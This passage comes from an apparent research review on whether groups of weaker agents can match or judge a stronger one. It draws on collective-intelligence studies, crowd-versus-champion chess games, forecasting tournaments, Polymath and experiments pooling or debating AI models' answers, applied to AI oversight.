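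The more surprising claim was that this factor was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. In the larger of the two studies, it correlated at 0.15 with their average intelligence, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. In 2017, Bates and Gupta also found a general factor, but in their data the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Their method separates the underlying factor from measurement error, which raises the figure, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

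The choice of tasks may explain some of it. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students. The members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on pattern puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests, but at only 0.24 with its total score across five kinds of task.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way members worked together predicted it best, followed by individual skill, which had a larger role than in the 2010 results, and then the make-up of the group. But Rowe and colleagues point out that Riedl's team used only its own studies, all with the same set of online tests, and left out other researchers' work, most of which disagreed with its conclusions.

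*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Many of the studies were too small to be conclusive. The factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on tasks outside the test. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 in the few studies that measured it, but three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28. This evidence does not clearly show that testing a group predicts its performance better than testing its members.

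There may be a single factor for some kinds of task but not others. A review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a general factor only for well-structured problems, such as logic puzzles. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley reanalysed the same 22 studies and now favour a model with separate components for memory, attention and reasoning.

A general factor describes differences between groups, so it would not show that groups beat their best members. A group could outscore the other groups on every task and still do worse than its own strongest member each time. The factor could help a developer choose between panels of overseers, but with a correlation of 0.26, a panel's general score would only weakly predict how well it answers a new kind of question.

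### From human groups to AI overseers

The people in these experiments differed much less in ability than a weak overseer and a frontier AI model might. In the room-assignment experiment, groups of three scored about 0.13 standard deviations above a random individual and 0.08 below the highest-scoring one, chosen by past scores. These two individuals were therefore only about a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the groups still scored slightly below the better one. This gives little reason to expect a group to match a much stronger reasoner.

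The experiment involved one far stronger solver, the computer program that found the best assignments, but nobody asked the groups to judge its work. They could easily have added up the points, checked that the assignment broke no rules, or compared its total with that of their own best attempt. Confirming that no better assignment existed would have been much harder, and the program could have missed one without the groups noticing.

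Demonstrability, or how easily people can recognise a right answer, also depends on who is judging. The online workers in *The Task Space* rated laboratory tasks that people can do with little training, so their demonstrability ratings apply to people much like themselves. Developers would have to measure demonstrability with the overseers they plan to use, on answers from a model as strong as the one those overseers will judge.

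The difficulties of working together may not carry over from human groups to AI models either. Copies of a model can exchange messages in seconds, and a developer can program them to submit the best answer they have found. This would remove some of the delays that held human groups back, but it would not help the copies recognise a better answer when they can't measure its quality.

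## Public contests between a crowd and one expert

Laboratory groups rarely face anyone much stronger than their own best member, but in some public chess games, thousands of amateurs vote on each move against a world champion. The amateurs can also check one another's ideas, since anyone with a board and enough time can look for a reply that refutes a suggested move.

### Kasparov versus the World

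In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, began a game on a Microsoft website against the World, a team open to anyone who wanted to vote on its moves. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 50,000 voters over four months. According to Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), the site posted Kasparov's latest move every other day, along with recommendations from four coaches aged 14 to 19. People then had 18 hours to vote, and the World played the move with the most votes.

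Few voters studied the position closely. Marko and Haworth put the usual turnout at about 5,000 in *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) and estimate that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that 2.4% of the votes on one turn were for illegal moves.

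Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach who had recently become US women's champion, connected the analysts with the voters. She read the bulletin board, exchanged ideas with stronger players, and kept a public analysis tree that set out the possible moves and the best known replies to each. The tree kept people from repeating one another's work and gave voters a detailed case for the move she recommended. On move 10 she proposed a queen move she had found. Nobody had played it in a recorded game, and Kasparov called it "a great move". From then until move 50, the World played every move she recommended, sometimes against the unanimous advice of the other three coaches. Two of those moves won the vote by less than one percentage point.

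Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning. Later analysis suggests he missed a win on move 38. By move 50 each side had a new queen, and computers have since proved that the position was a draw with best play.

On moves 51 and 52, voters narrowly rejected Krush's recommendations. Some people claimed to have rigged the first of these votes, and Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Another participant then proved otherwise by single-handedly casting about 5% of the votes on move 53 for a move that gave away the queen. The World could still have drawn after moves 51 and 52, though many analysts blamed those votes for the loss. It made the losing mistake on move 54, when it sacrificed a pawn on the advice of Krush and other bulletin-board analysts. Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated of the four coaches, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw.

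On move 58, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and voters chose a move that the analysts already knew would lose. Her preferred move would also have lost, but more slowly. The World resigned after 62 moves.

In Steiner's terms, move 54 was a process loss, because the voters were offered the right move and chose another. But they had good reason to follow Krush, whose advice had worked for 40 moves, and they had less than a day to compare two long analyses of an endgame that nobody fully understood. Relying on one well-organised group of analysts had protected the World from its weaker voters, but it also meant that when those analysts were wrong, most of the votes were too.

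### What the crowd added

Nielsen argues that coordination through Krush made the World stronger than any of its members. A chess player who replied to the essay objected that the average voter's ability was irrelevant, because a team of Kasparov and 20 beginners who followed his advice would play as well as Kasparov alone. The World's best analysts were very strong, and one of them, the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the game.

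By the same player's estimate, Kasparov's rating was about 150 points above Khalifman's and 300 to 400 above Krush's. In the rating system that chess uses, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Khalifman would therefore expect to score about 30% against Kasparov, and Krush between 9% and 15%. A long, balanced game is much less surprising from a team advised by Khalifman than from a team of average voters. A single loss can't show whether the team was stronger than Khalifman alone.

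Weaker players contributed some of the analysis. On move 19, people on the bulletin board found a flaw in a recommendation by Khalifman's group of Russian grandmasters, and the World played a different move. Demonstrability makes this kind of help possible, since a weaker player who finds a refutation can show it to a grandmaster.

The votes themselves added less, but they also did less harm than one might expect. If half the voters pick at random from 30 legal moves and the other half choose between two good moves that the coaches recommend, each bad move gets less than 2% of the vote and at least one good move gets more than 25%. As with repeated samples from one model, scattered mistakes don't change the result. A bad move wins only if many voters choose the same one.

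Slow play also helped the World. Kasparov's ability to calculate many moves ahead in his head gave him less of an advantage against people who could move pieces around on a board, look up old games and run chess programs overnight. The player who replied to Nielsen reported that opponents he could beat blindfolded in ordinary games were hard to beat at one move a day. But Kasparov also had time, advisers and programs, and he read the World's public discussions. The game was therefore more like a contest between two teams, one with a much stronger leader, than one between a crowd and one person.

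The chess programs of 1999 helped neither side much in the final endgame. Krush thought that relying on them contributed to the World's choice on move 52.

### Later games

Three years before Kasparov's game, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd that had much less help coordinating. The best results came from a smaller and more committed team on the website Chessgames.com. Sandler and other team members report three wins, three draws and no losses in *How a gang of amateurs bested some of the strongest players* (2011). Their opponents included two former world champions of correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move.

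More than 5,000 people had registered, but far fewer decided the moves. In one game the two leading moves tied at 164 votes each. The team usually had two or three days per move, discussed its plans in private and heavily used chess engines, programs that analyse positions. Its opponents could use engines too. Sandler argues that the team won by knowing when to overrule the engines, citing a strong pawn move that was not among the engine's top ten choices. In the sixth game the opponent wanted a faster pace of one day per move, which made it harder for the team to organise.

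Chess.com revived the larger format in 2024 for the 25th anniversary of Kasparov's game. The table lists the first four games of the revival in order.

| Opponent | People who took part | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan Anand, former world champion | 68,969 | Lost in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen, world number one | About 143,000 | Drew in 32 moves |
| Levy Rozman, international master | 225,054 | Lost in 41 moves |
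| Judit Polgár, grandmaster | About 77,000 | Lost in 27 moves |

The crowd drew with Carlsen, its strongest opponent, but lost to its weakest, who held the title of international master, one rank below grandmaster. So it is hard to treat the Carlsen game as a measure of how well crowds play.

That game ran from 4 April to May 2025 and lasted six and a half weeks, according to Michigan Public (2025). Under the rules in Chess.com's notice of the game, *Announcing*, the crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move, the move with the most votes was played, and anyone who voted at least once counted as a participant. The pieces began in a semi-random arrangement, which made memorised openings useless. Chess.com predicted in the notice that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win.

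Only a fraction of the 143,000 players who faced Magnus Carlsen voted on each move. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that they cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move and, on average, fewer than four per player. Five coaches advised the players. *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* lists only one grandmaster among them, and all five were far weaker than Carlsen.

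On move 5, 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning. In *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, Fischwitsch, one of the coaches, credits a large effort in the discussion with changing the result. The votes were far from independent, and the coaches took advantage of this by trying to give good moves an early lead so that later voters would join in.

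On move 12 the voters ignored the discussion and pushed a pawn to attack Carlsen's queen. Fischwitsch called this a positional mistake. Carlsen was pleased at first, but later decided the move was good, because he had overlooked the crowd's follow-up. He also thought he had played imprecisely after getting a slightly better position.

Voters made a similar pawn advance against Rozman, again contrary to the coaches' advice. This time, TarjeiJS writes in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, it gave Rozman the initiative and an excellent square for his knight. The crowd later fell into a trap and lost its queen. In both games, whether the tempting attack hurt the voters depended on details of the position that most of them probably hadn't seen.

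Chess is also hard for a group that is usually right, because one bad move can lose the game. Each vote pools opinions on a single move, but avoiding defeat is a conjunctive task, meaning that the group must avoid a losing mistake on every move. If a crowd has a 98% chance of avoiding a losing mistake on each move, it has a 52% chance of getting through 32 moves without one and a 29% chance of getting through 62. *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves* reports Polgár's view that a single mistake in the opening decided her game. An opponent can also make the crowd's mistakes more likely. McShane (2024) praises Anand for choosing a murky opening in which the crowd had many ways to go wrong.

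Speed seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. In November 2024, more than 106,000 people played the grandmaster Hans Niemann, with 30 seconds for each vote. According to World Chess, they chose from moves that an AI system had suggested at grandmaster, advanced and amateur level. Niemann won (*Hans Niemann vs You*, 2024). The suggestions were of mixed quality and the voters had no time to discuss them, so we can't separate the effect of speed from that of the advice.

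Engines also make the recent games harder to interpret. They are now far stronger than Carlsen, so a few people posting an engine's moves could have given the crowd everything it needed for a draw. The near-disaster on move 5 suggests that most voters were not following an engine, but some of the people who persuaded them may have been.

These games show that a crowd of mostly weaker players can draw with the world's best player under some conditions. We can't tell which conditions were responsible, because the coaches, pace, engines, format and opponent all changed from game to game. A better test would have the same opponent play several games against the coaches alone and several against the coaches with a voting crowd, all at the same pace. The games also don't show how often crowds usually succeed, because organisers pick famous opponents and games with surprising results get more attention.

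### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because many people answer the same questions, and their answers can eventually be checked against what happened. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. It asked competing teams for probabilities of political and economic events, such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and recruited thousands of volunteers.

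The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then moved the weighted average closer to 0 or 100%, a step called extremising. This can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts out at even odds and two people have separate pieces of evidence, each of which would justify a forecast of 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces should say about 84%. If both people had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse.

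In a 2015 book, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. They also report that only one of about 2,800 volunteers, a retired programmer named Doug Lorch, did better than the project's extremised average in the second year.

By the strict definition, the crowd fell just short of strong synergy. But an organisation choosing one forecaster in advance would have beaten the formula only by picking Lorch. His result does not seem to be luck, since he had also finished near the top the year before. More generally, about 70% of the "superforecasters", the top 2% in a given year, kept that status the next year.

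The project could give its best forecasters more weight because it regularly found out which forecasts had been right. Its volunteers also competed with one another, and none of them was as far above the rest as Kasparov was above an average voter. The tournament is good evidence that a weighted crowd can match nearly all of its members, but it did not test whether a crowd can judge a much better forecaster's predictions.

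### The first Polymath project

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem together in public. He proposed finding a new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem. In one version of the theorem, anyone who marks a fixed share of the cells on a noughts-and-crosses board, even 1%, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. The existing proof used advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

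Participants posted partial ideas as blog comments. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved the problem. The proof turned out to be correct, and it used a different approach from the one he had first suggested.

The contributors included a schoolteacher, but a small core did much of the work. Two of its members, Gowers and Terence Tao, had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Nobody knows how long the two would have taken alone, so it is hard to say what the others added. Among later Polymath projects, one helped lower a famous bound on the gaps between prime numbers, while others stalled.

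Participants in this group checked each other's work well. Someone could propose a half-formed idea at little risk, because another participant would usually notice if it failed, and the final proof didn't depend on anyone's reputation. But most of the checkers were professional mathematicians. A crowd of laypeople as large as the one that played Carlsen could have voted on every step without being able to tell whether the proof was sound.

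## Experiments that pool the separate answers of several AI models

Experimenters have more control over AI models than organisers have over public chess games. They can put the same question to 30 copies of one model, or to nine models from different companies, keep every answer, and calculate the score that each way of combining them would have produced.

### Thirty answers from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected about 68 million answers from 13 open-weight models working in teams of up to 30. The models had between 3 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size), and all were far weaker than today's best. Besides the Fermi problems described earlier, the teams answered five sets of questions with definite answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), GSM-Hard (the same problems with larger numbers), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Hard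 (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

The table shows results for teams made up of copies of one model, averaged over the 13 models. The vote selects the most common answer.

| Questions | One answer right | Vote of 30 right | At least one of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
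| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

On GSM8K, at least one of 30 attempts was right 20 percentage points more often than a single attempt was, but voting did not improve accuracy over a single attempt. Lucky guesses can inflate the rate of at least one right answer on multiple-choice questions, but a model is unlikely to guess the answer to a GSM8K problem.

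The vote's accuracy stays flat because copies of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their results had an average correlation of 0.78, so 30 copies are worth about 1.3 independent votes.

Making the copies answer more randomly did not make their vote more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult four-option science questions. At the most random setting, the share of questions with at least one right answer among 30 answers rose from 33% to 47%, but the vote's accuracy fell from 31% to 29%. The extra variety produced more wrong answers to choose from and rarely changed which answer was most common.

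The prompts probably made voting look less useful than it is, because they told models to give the final answer first and explain it afterwards. In one GSM8K problem, a man has to warm his house by 20 degrees, and each log he burns adds 5. One model answered 6, then worked out in its explanation that the answer was 4. Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering despite the prompt, and voting over 30 answers was 7.2 and 2.8 points more accurate for them than a single answer. For the others, voting changed accuracy by at most one point. A model that reasons first can make a different mistake each time, so its other answers can outvote a wrong one. However, one of these two models often ran out of space before finishing, so part of its gain may have come from finished answers making up for unfinished ones.

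### Mixing different models

Different models should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer. On questions with definite answers, the models' vote was right 39.8% of the time. The vote showed weak synergy because it beat the models' average accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, but not strong synergy, because it was 2.5 points below the best model.

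The same five models did much better on Fermi problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means an estimate is ten times too high or too low. They capped errors at 3. The pool's estimate was the average of its members' estimates on this scale.

| Estimator | Average error | Within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average member of the pool | 1.95 | 28% |
| Best member of the pool | 1.80 | 34% |
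| The pool of five | 1.45 | 38% |
| Two models of 14 billion parameters, one estimate each | 1.59 and 1.66 | 38% and 39% |

This is strong synergy, and the pool also had a lower average error than two larger models outside the group. Its error of 1.45 corresponds to a factor of about 28, compared with about 40 for the larger models. Averaging five estimates from either larger model barely reduced its error, so having more attempts does not by itself explain the pool's advantage. The pool came within a factor of ten no more often than the larger models did, so its lower average error probably came from smaller misses.

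Averaging can beat the best model because errors in opposite directions cancel, and these five models tended to err in different directions. One overestimated by a factor of about five on average, while another slightly underestimated. The models were also closer in ability on Fermi problems than on the other questions, so giving them equal weight lost less of the best model's advantage.

Copies of a single model can't cancel their errors in this way. In one problem, five copies of a model estimated how long a line all the people in Australia would make if they joined hands. All five multiplied the population by an arm span, but four gave a final answer about ten times smaller than their own explanations supported, and the average was also ten times too small.

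Some of the reference answers to the Fermi problems are clearly wrong. On 144 of the 529 problems, the reference differed from the models' median estimate by more than a factor of a thousand. Removing these problems raised every score, but the scores from averaging copies of one model still changed little as copies were added. The filter would also remove a problem with a correct reference answer if most of the models had made the same enormous mistake.

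### Pooled forecasts

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether weaker models can together match a stronger one. They used forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI models' probability forecasts of future events once the outcomes are known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

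Peng and colleagues arranged 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They used half of each group's questions to set the weights for combining each pair of models. On the other half, they identified the strongest forecaster and compared it with every pair of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. But each group's best pair will look good partly by luck, because Peng and colleagues chose it from as many as 136 pairs using the same questions on which they scored it. Across all the pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest forecaster with learned weights, and only 6% did with a simple average. The 28% is closer to what a developer could expect from choosing a pair at random. A developer who first measured the pairs on older questions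 might do better, but the results from the 11 groups don't show this.

The weights could also lower the forecasts, because Peng and colleagues did not require them to add up to one. In one group, the best pair's weights were 0.45 and 0.23, so if both models gave an event a 60% chance, the formula gave it 41%. Lowering forecasts this way improves the score of any forecaster who says "yes" too readily. In the five groups where pairs gained most, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so much of the gain may have come from lowering the forecasts rather than combining them.

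To check this, Peng and colleagues corrected each weaker model's forecasts separately, without combining any. The best corrected model matched the strongest forecaster in seven groups, but matched the best pair in only two. Combining forecasts therefore seems to have helped beyond the correction. But they did not correct the strongest forecaster's forecasts, and doing so could have made it harder to beat.

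"Strongest" here also means only the best forecaster among the versions compared. Peng and colleagues represented each family of models by the version that had answered the most questions, whatever its prompt or access to information. In one group the strongest forecaster was Llama 3.3 70B, ahead of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are usually more capable. Some pairs may therefore have beaten a less capable model that happened to give better-adjusted probabilities.

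Adding more models to the pool barely changed the number of successful groups, which rose from 11 to 12 with three forecasters and was 11 again with four or five.

### Panels that evaluate answers

Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers, and some use a panel in the hope that its members will correct one another's mistakes. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families. In two of the tests, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, they chose the better of two explanations. For each item, 100 people had already given an answer, and the majority's choice counted as correct.

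On the main test, the panel's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

The panel scored 72.0% on this test, and its best judge scored 71.8%. On the other two tests, and on a fourth in which judges chose the better of two AI responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. As in most comparisons of this kind, Kohli identified the best judge only after marking the answers.

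Some of this could be disagreement about ambiguous sentences rather than error, since people were also divided on many items. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three language tests. That comparison favours people, because Kohli's method treats the majority human answer as correct and counts it as a shared error if all the models read a sentence differently from most people.

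Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found even less benefit from a panel. They had 16 small models mark solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The best single judge agreed with a marking program 89.55% of the time. They also tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from the five best judges, and the best jury reached 89.61%. The 0.06-point difference is well within the margin of error, even before allowing for the choice of the best of ten. The judges had an easier job than most overseers because they saw the correct answer to each question, but even the best got about one verdict in ten wrong.

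Kohli also describes a better result for panels from Verga and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a panel of smaller models judged better than a single large model on six datasets. The results are compatible, because a panel can beat one particular large model and still do no better than its own best member.

### How far models share their mistakes

A cheaper kind of panel asks one judge the same question several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested such panels on LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead judges. Their smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. With only 419 pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Across all such panels in the study, predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the panel's accuracy by 8 to 9 points, but predictions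 that used the measured correlation between errors were typically off by less than one point.

The table lists error correlations from three of these projects. The last column gives the upper limit on effective votes at each correlation, however large the panel.

| Members | Error correlation | Limit on effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model answering questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.78 on average | 1.3 |
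| Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Five models chosen because they voted well together (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Copies of one Qwen3 judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94 to 0.97 | About 1 |
| Copies of one MiniMax judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |

Mixing models lowers the correlation between their errors, but choosing them from different companies does not guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the errors of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.60 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their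 errors more alike.

Models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Kohli tried to allow for this by sorting items by how much people disagreed about them. Independent judges facing the same mix of items should have reached about 94% on the main test, 22 points above the real panel, and difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the shortfall. This measure of difficulty is crude, however, because a sentence can be easy for people and still confuse every model. Why the models fail together hardly matters for a vote, because the panel fails on any question that most of its members get wrong.

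Panel members can share biases unrelated to the question. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses a judge saw, the smallest judge changed its verdict 32% of the time and the newest MiniMax judge 15% of the time. A developer can correct for this by showing every pair in both orders. Adding another judge would help only if it did not tend to favour the same position.

### Adding a weaker model to a stronger one

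*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a weaker model can add anything to a strong one, using 150 competition mathematics questions and three open models. Each model was first scored on a vote over 16 of its own attempts. The weakest (R1-8B) was right 69.6% of the time, the middle one (gpt-oss-20b) 81.3% and the strongest (Qwen3-30B) 84.2%.

In each test, one model's vote was the default answer. A second model, the helper, attempted the same question eight times, and its answer replaced the default only if enough of those attempts agreed. When at least five of the eight had to agree, the weakest model's accuracy rose by 7 points to about 77% with the middle model as helper, and by 14 points to about 84% with the strongest. But both pairs scored lower than the helper alone, by 4.7 points for the middle model and 0.7 for the strongest. The smaller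 difference could be due to chance.

The pair does worse because this rule keeps the weaker model's answer whenever too few of the stronger model's attempts agree, which happens more often as the rule requires more agreement. When seven of the eight attempts had to agree, the weakest model paired with the strongest reached only about 75%. A simple vote over the stronger model's eight attempts scored higher than the pair at every required level of agreement, without using the weaker model's 16 attempts.

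When Ma and Zhang paired their two stronger models, which were only about three points apart, the pair did not perform clearly better or worse than the strongest model alone. This is consistent with the theory of weighted votes, in which a much weaker member should almost never overrule a stronger one. That theory may also explain why the five-model vote, which weighted every model equally, did worse than its best member on questions with definite answers.

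### Choosing among many attempts with an imperfect checker

Instead of taking a vote, a developer can use a checker to pick the best attempt. The checker might be another model, a set of tests for a computer program, or a person. A perfect checker would match the last column of the first table, since it would find a right answer whenever there was one. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the 16 attempts included a right answer 87.7% of the time, while the vote was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the attempts included a right answer only 43% of the time, so no method of choosing among them could have corrected more than 43% of the vote's errors.

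Real checkers also accept some wrong answers, and these false positives limit how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time. Its checker accepts 95% of right answers and, by mistake, 20% of wrong ones. The model keeps trying until the checker accepts something. On any attempt, the checker accepts a right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% and a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

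57 / (57 + 8) ≈ 88%

More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but an accepted answer is no more trustworthy on the hundredth attempt than on the first. After five attempts, the checker has accepted an answer 99.5% of the time, so further attempts add almost nothing. The weak model can never match a model that is right 90% of the time, however many attempts it makes.

The limit is lower if some questions are harder than others. If the model is right 90% of the time on five-eighths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, it still averages 60%. The correlation between its attempts is about 0.63, less than the average that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

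| | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| Unlimited attempts, equally hard questions | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Unlimited attempts, easy and hard questions | 74% | 26% | 0% |

With a mix of easy and hard questions, going from one attempt to unlimited attempts raises the share of right answers by 17 points and the share of wrong answers by 18. The extra attempts mostly go to hard questions, where nearly all the model's answers are wrong and an accepted answer is more likely to be a false positive. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer would do slightly better by stopping after one attempt and leaving the remaining questions unanswered.

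Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this problem in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). They studied models that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. The tests missed some errors, and weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed. Stroebl and colleagues concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak enough model match a much stronger one's first attempt. When they counted a faulty program as worse than none, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

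A better checker raises the limit. To reach 90% in the example with equally hard questions, the checker would have to accept no more than 16% of wrong answers, and to reach 99%, no more than 1.4%. Combining several weak checkers is one way to get closer to these rates, but correlated errors limit panels of checkers as they do panels of voters. If two checkers like the one above make independent mistakes and both must accept an answer, 97% of accepted answers are right. If the second checker also accepts 70% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, only 91% are right.

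In 2025, Saad-Falcon and colleagues showed that combining checkers can still work well. Their system, Weaver, had Llama 3.3 70B produce many answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, then chose among them using a weighted combination of judges and scoring models no larger than Llama itself. Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model at the time. This is one of the clearest cases of weaker models together matching a stronger one outside the group. However, Weaver could choose a right answer only if Llama had produced one in at least one of its attempts.

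Weaver estimates each checker's reliability largely from how the checkers agree and disagree, so it needs fewer questions with known answers. This is risky when checkers make the same mistakes, because they will seem to confirm each other. Kohli tried an older method of this kind on the nine judges. It raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one test but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on another.

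The kind of check seems to matter more than the number of checks. Ma and Zhang tried several ways of overruling a vote on their mathematics questions. In one, they asked the model to judge its own leading answers and overruled the vote only when its judgements were unanimous. This improved accuracy by about 0.1 points. In another, they had the same model write eight programs to calculate the answer and accepted a new answer when six agreed. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. A program can succeed where reasoning fails, for example by trying every possibility. In a separate test, a much larger model chose among the five leading answers of the weakest model. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 1.1 on another.

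An overseer would normally check a stronger model's answers rather than many attempts by a weak one. If the checker in the example were just as good at judging a model that is right 90% of the time, the answers it accepted would be right 98% of the time. But a stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to catch, and the developer needs questions with known answers to find out how many the checker misses. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of known answers needed, even with the best statistical correction.

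## Experiments in which AI models discuss before they answer

Voting takes no account of arguments, so if one model in five can explain why the other four are wrong, it is still outvoted. Letting the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers might solve this, as discussion did for many of the human groups that attempted Wason's card problem.

Typically, each model first answers alone. It then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, repeating this step for a few rounds. The most common final answer becomes the group's. Researchers usually call this procedure multi-agent debate, but it resembles a committee meeting more than the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, because the models have equal status, none has to defend an assigned side, and there is no judge.

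### Discussion compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether discussion adds anything to voting. They gave five copies of a model seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One copy | Vote without discussion | Two rounds of discussion | Five rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
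| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The vote did best for both models. For Qwen, its lead over two rounds of discussion came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods tied at about 73%.

To explain why discussion helps so little, Choi and colleagues model each copy as counting the others' answers as votes. Suppose a copy leans 60% towards the right answer, as if it had already seen ten answers and six were right. It then reads five more from copies with the same leaning, and on average three of those are right. That makes 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may move a copy towards or away from the right answer, but the average doesn't change.

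Discussion can make the final vote less accurate. In the opening example, voting raised accuracy from 60% to 68% because the five members' errors were independent. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, that gain disappears.

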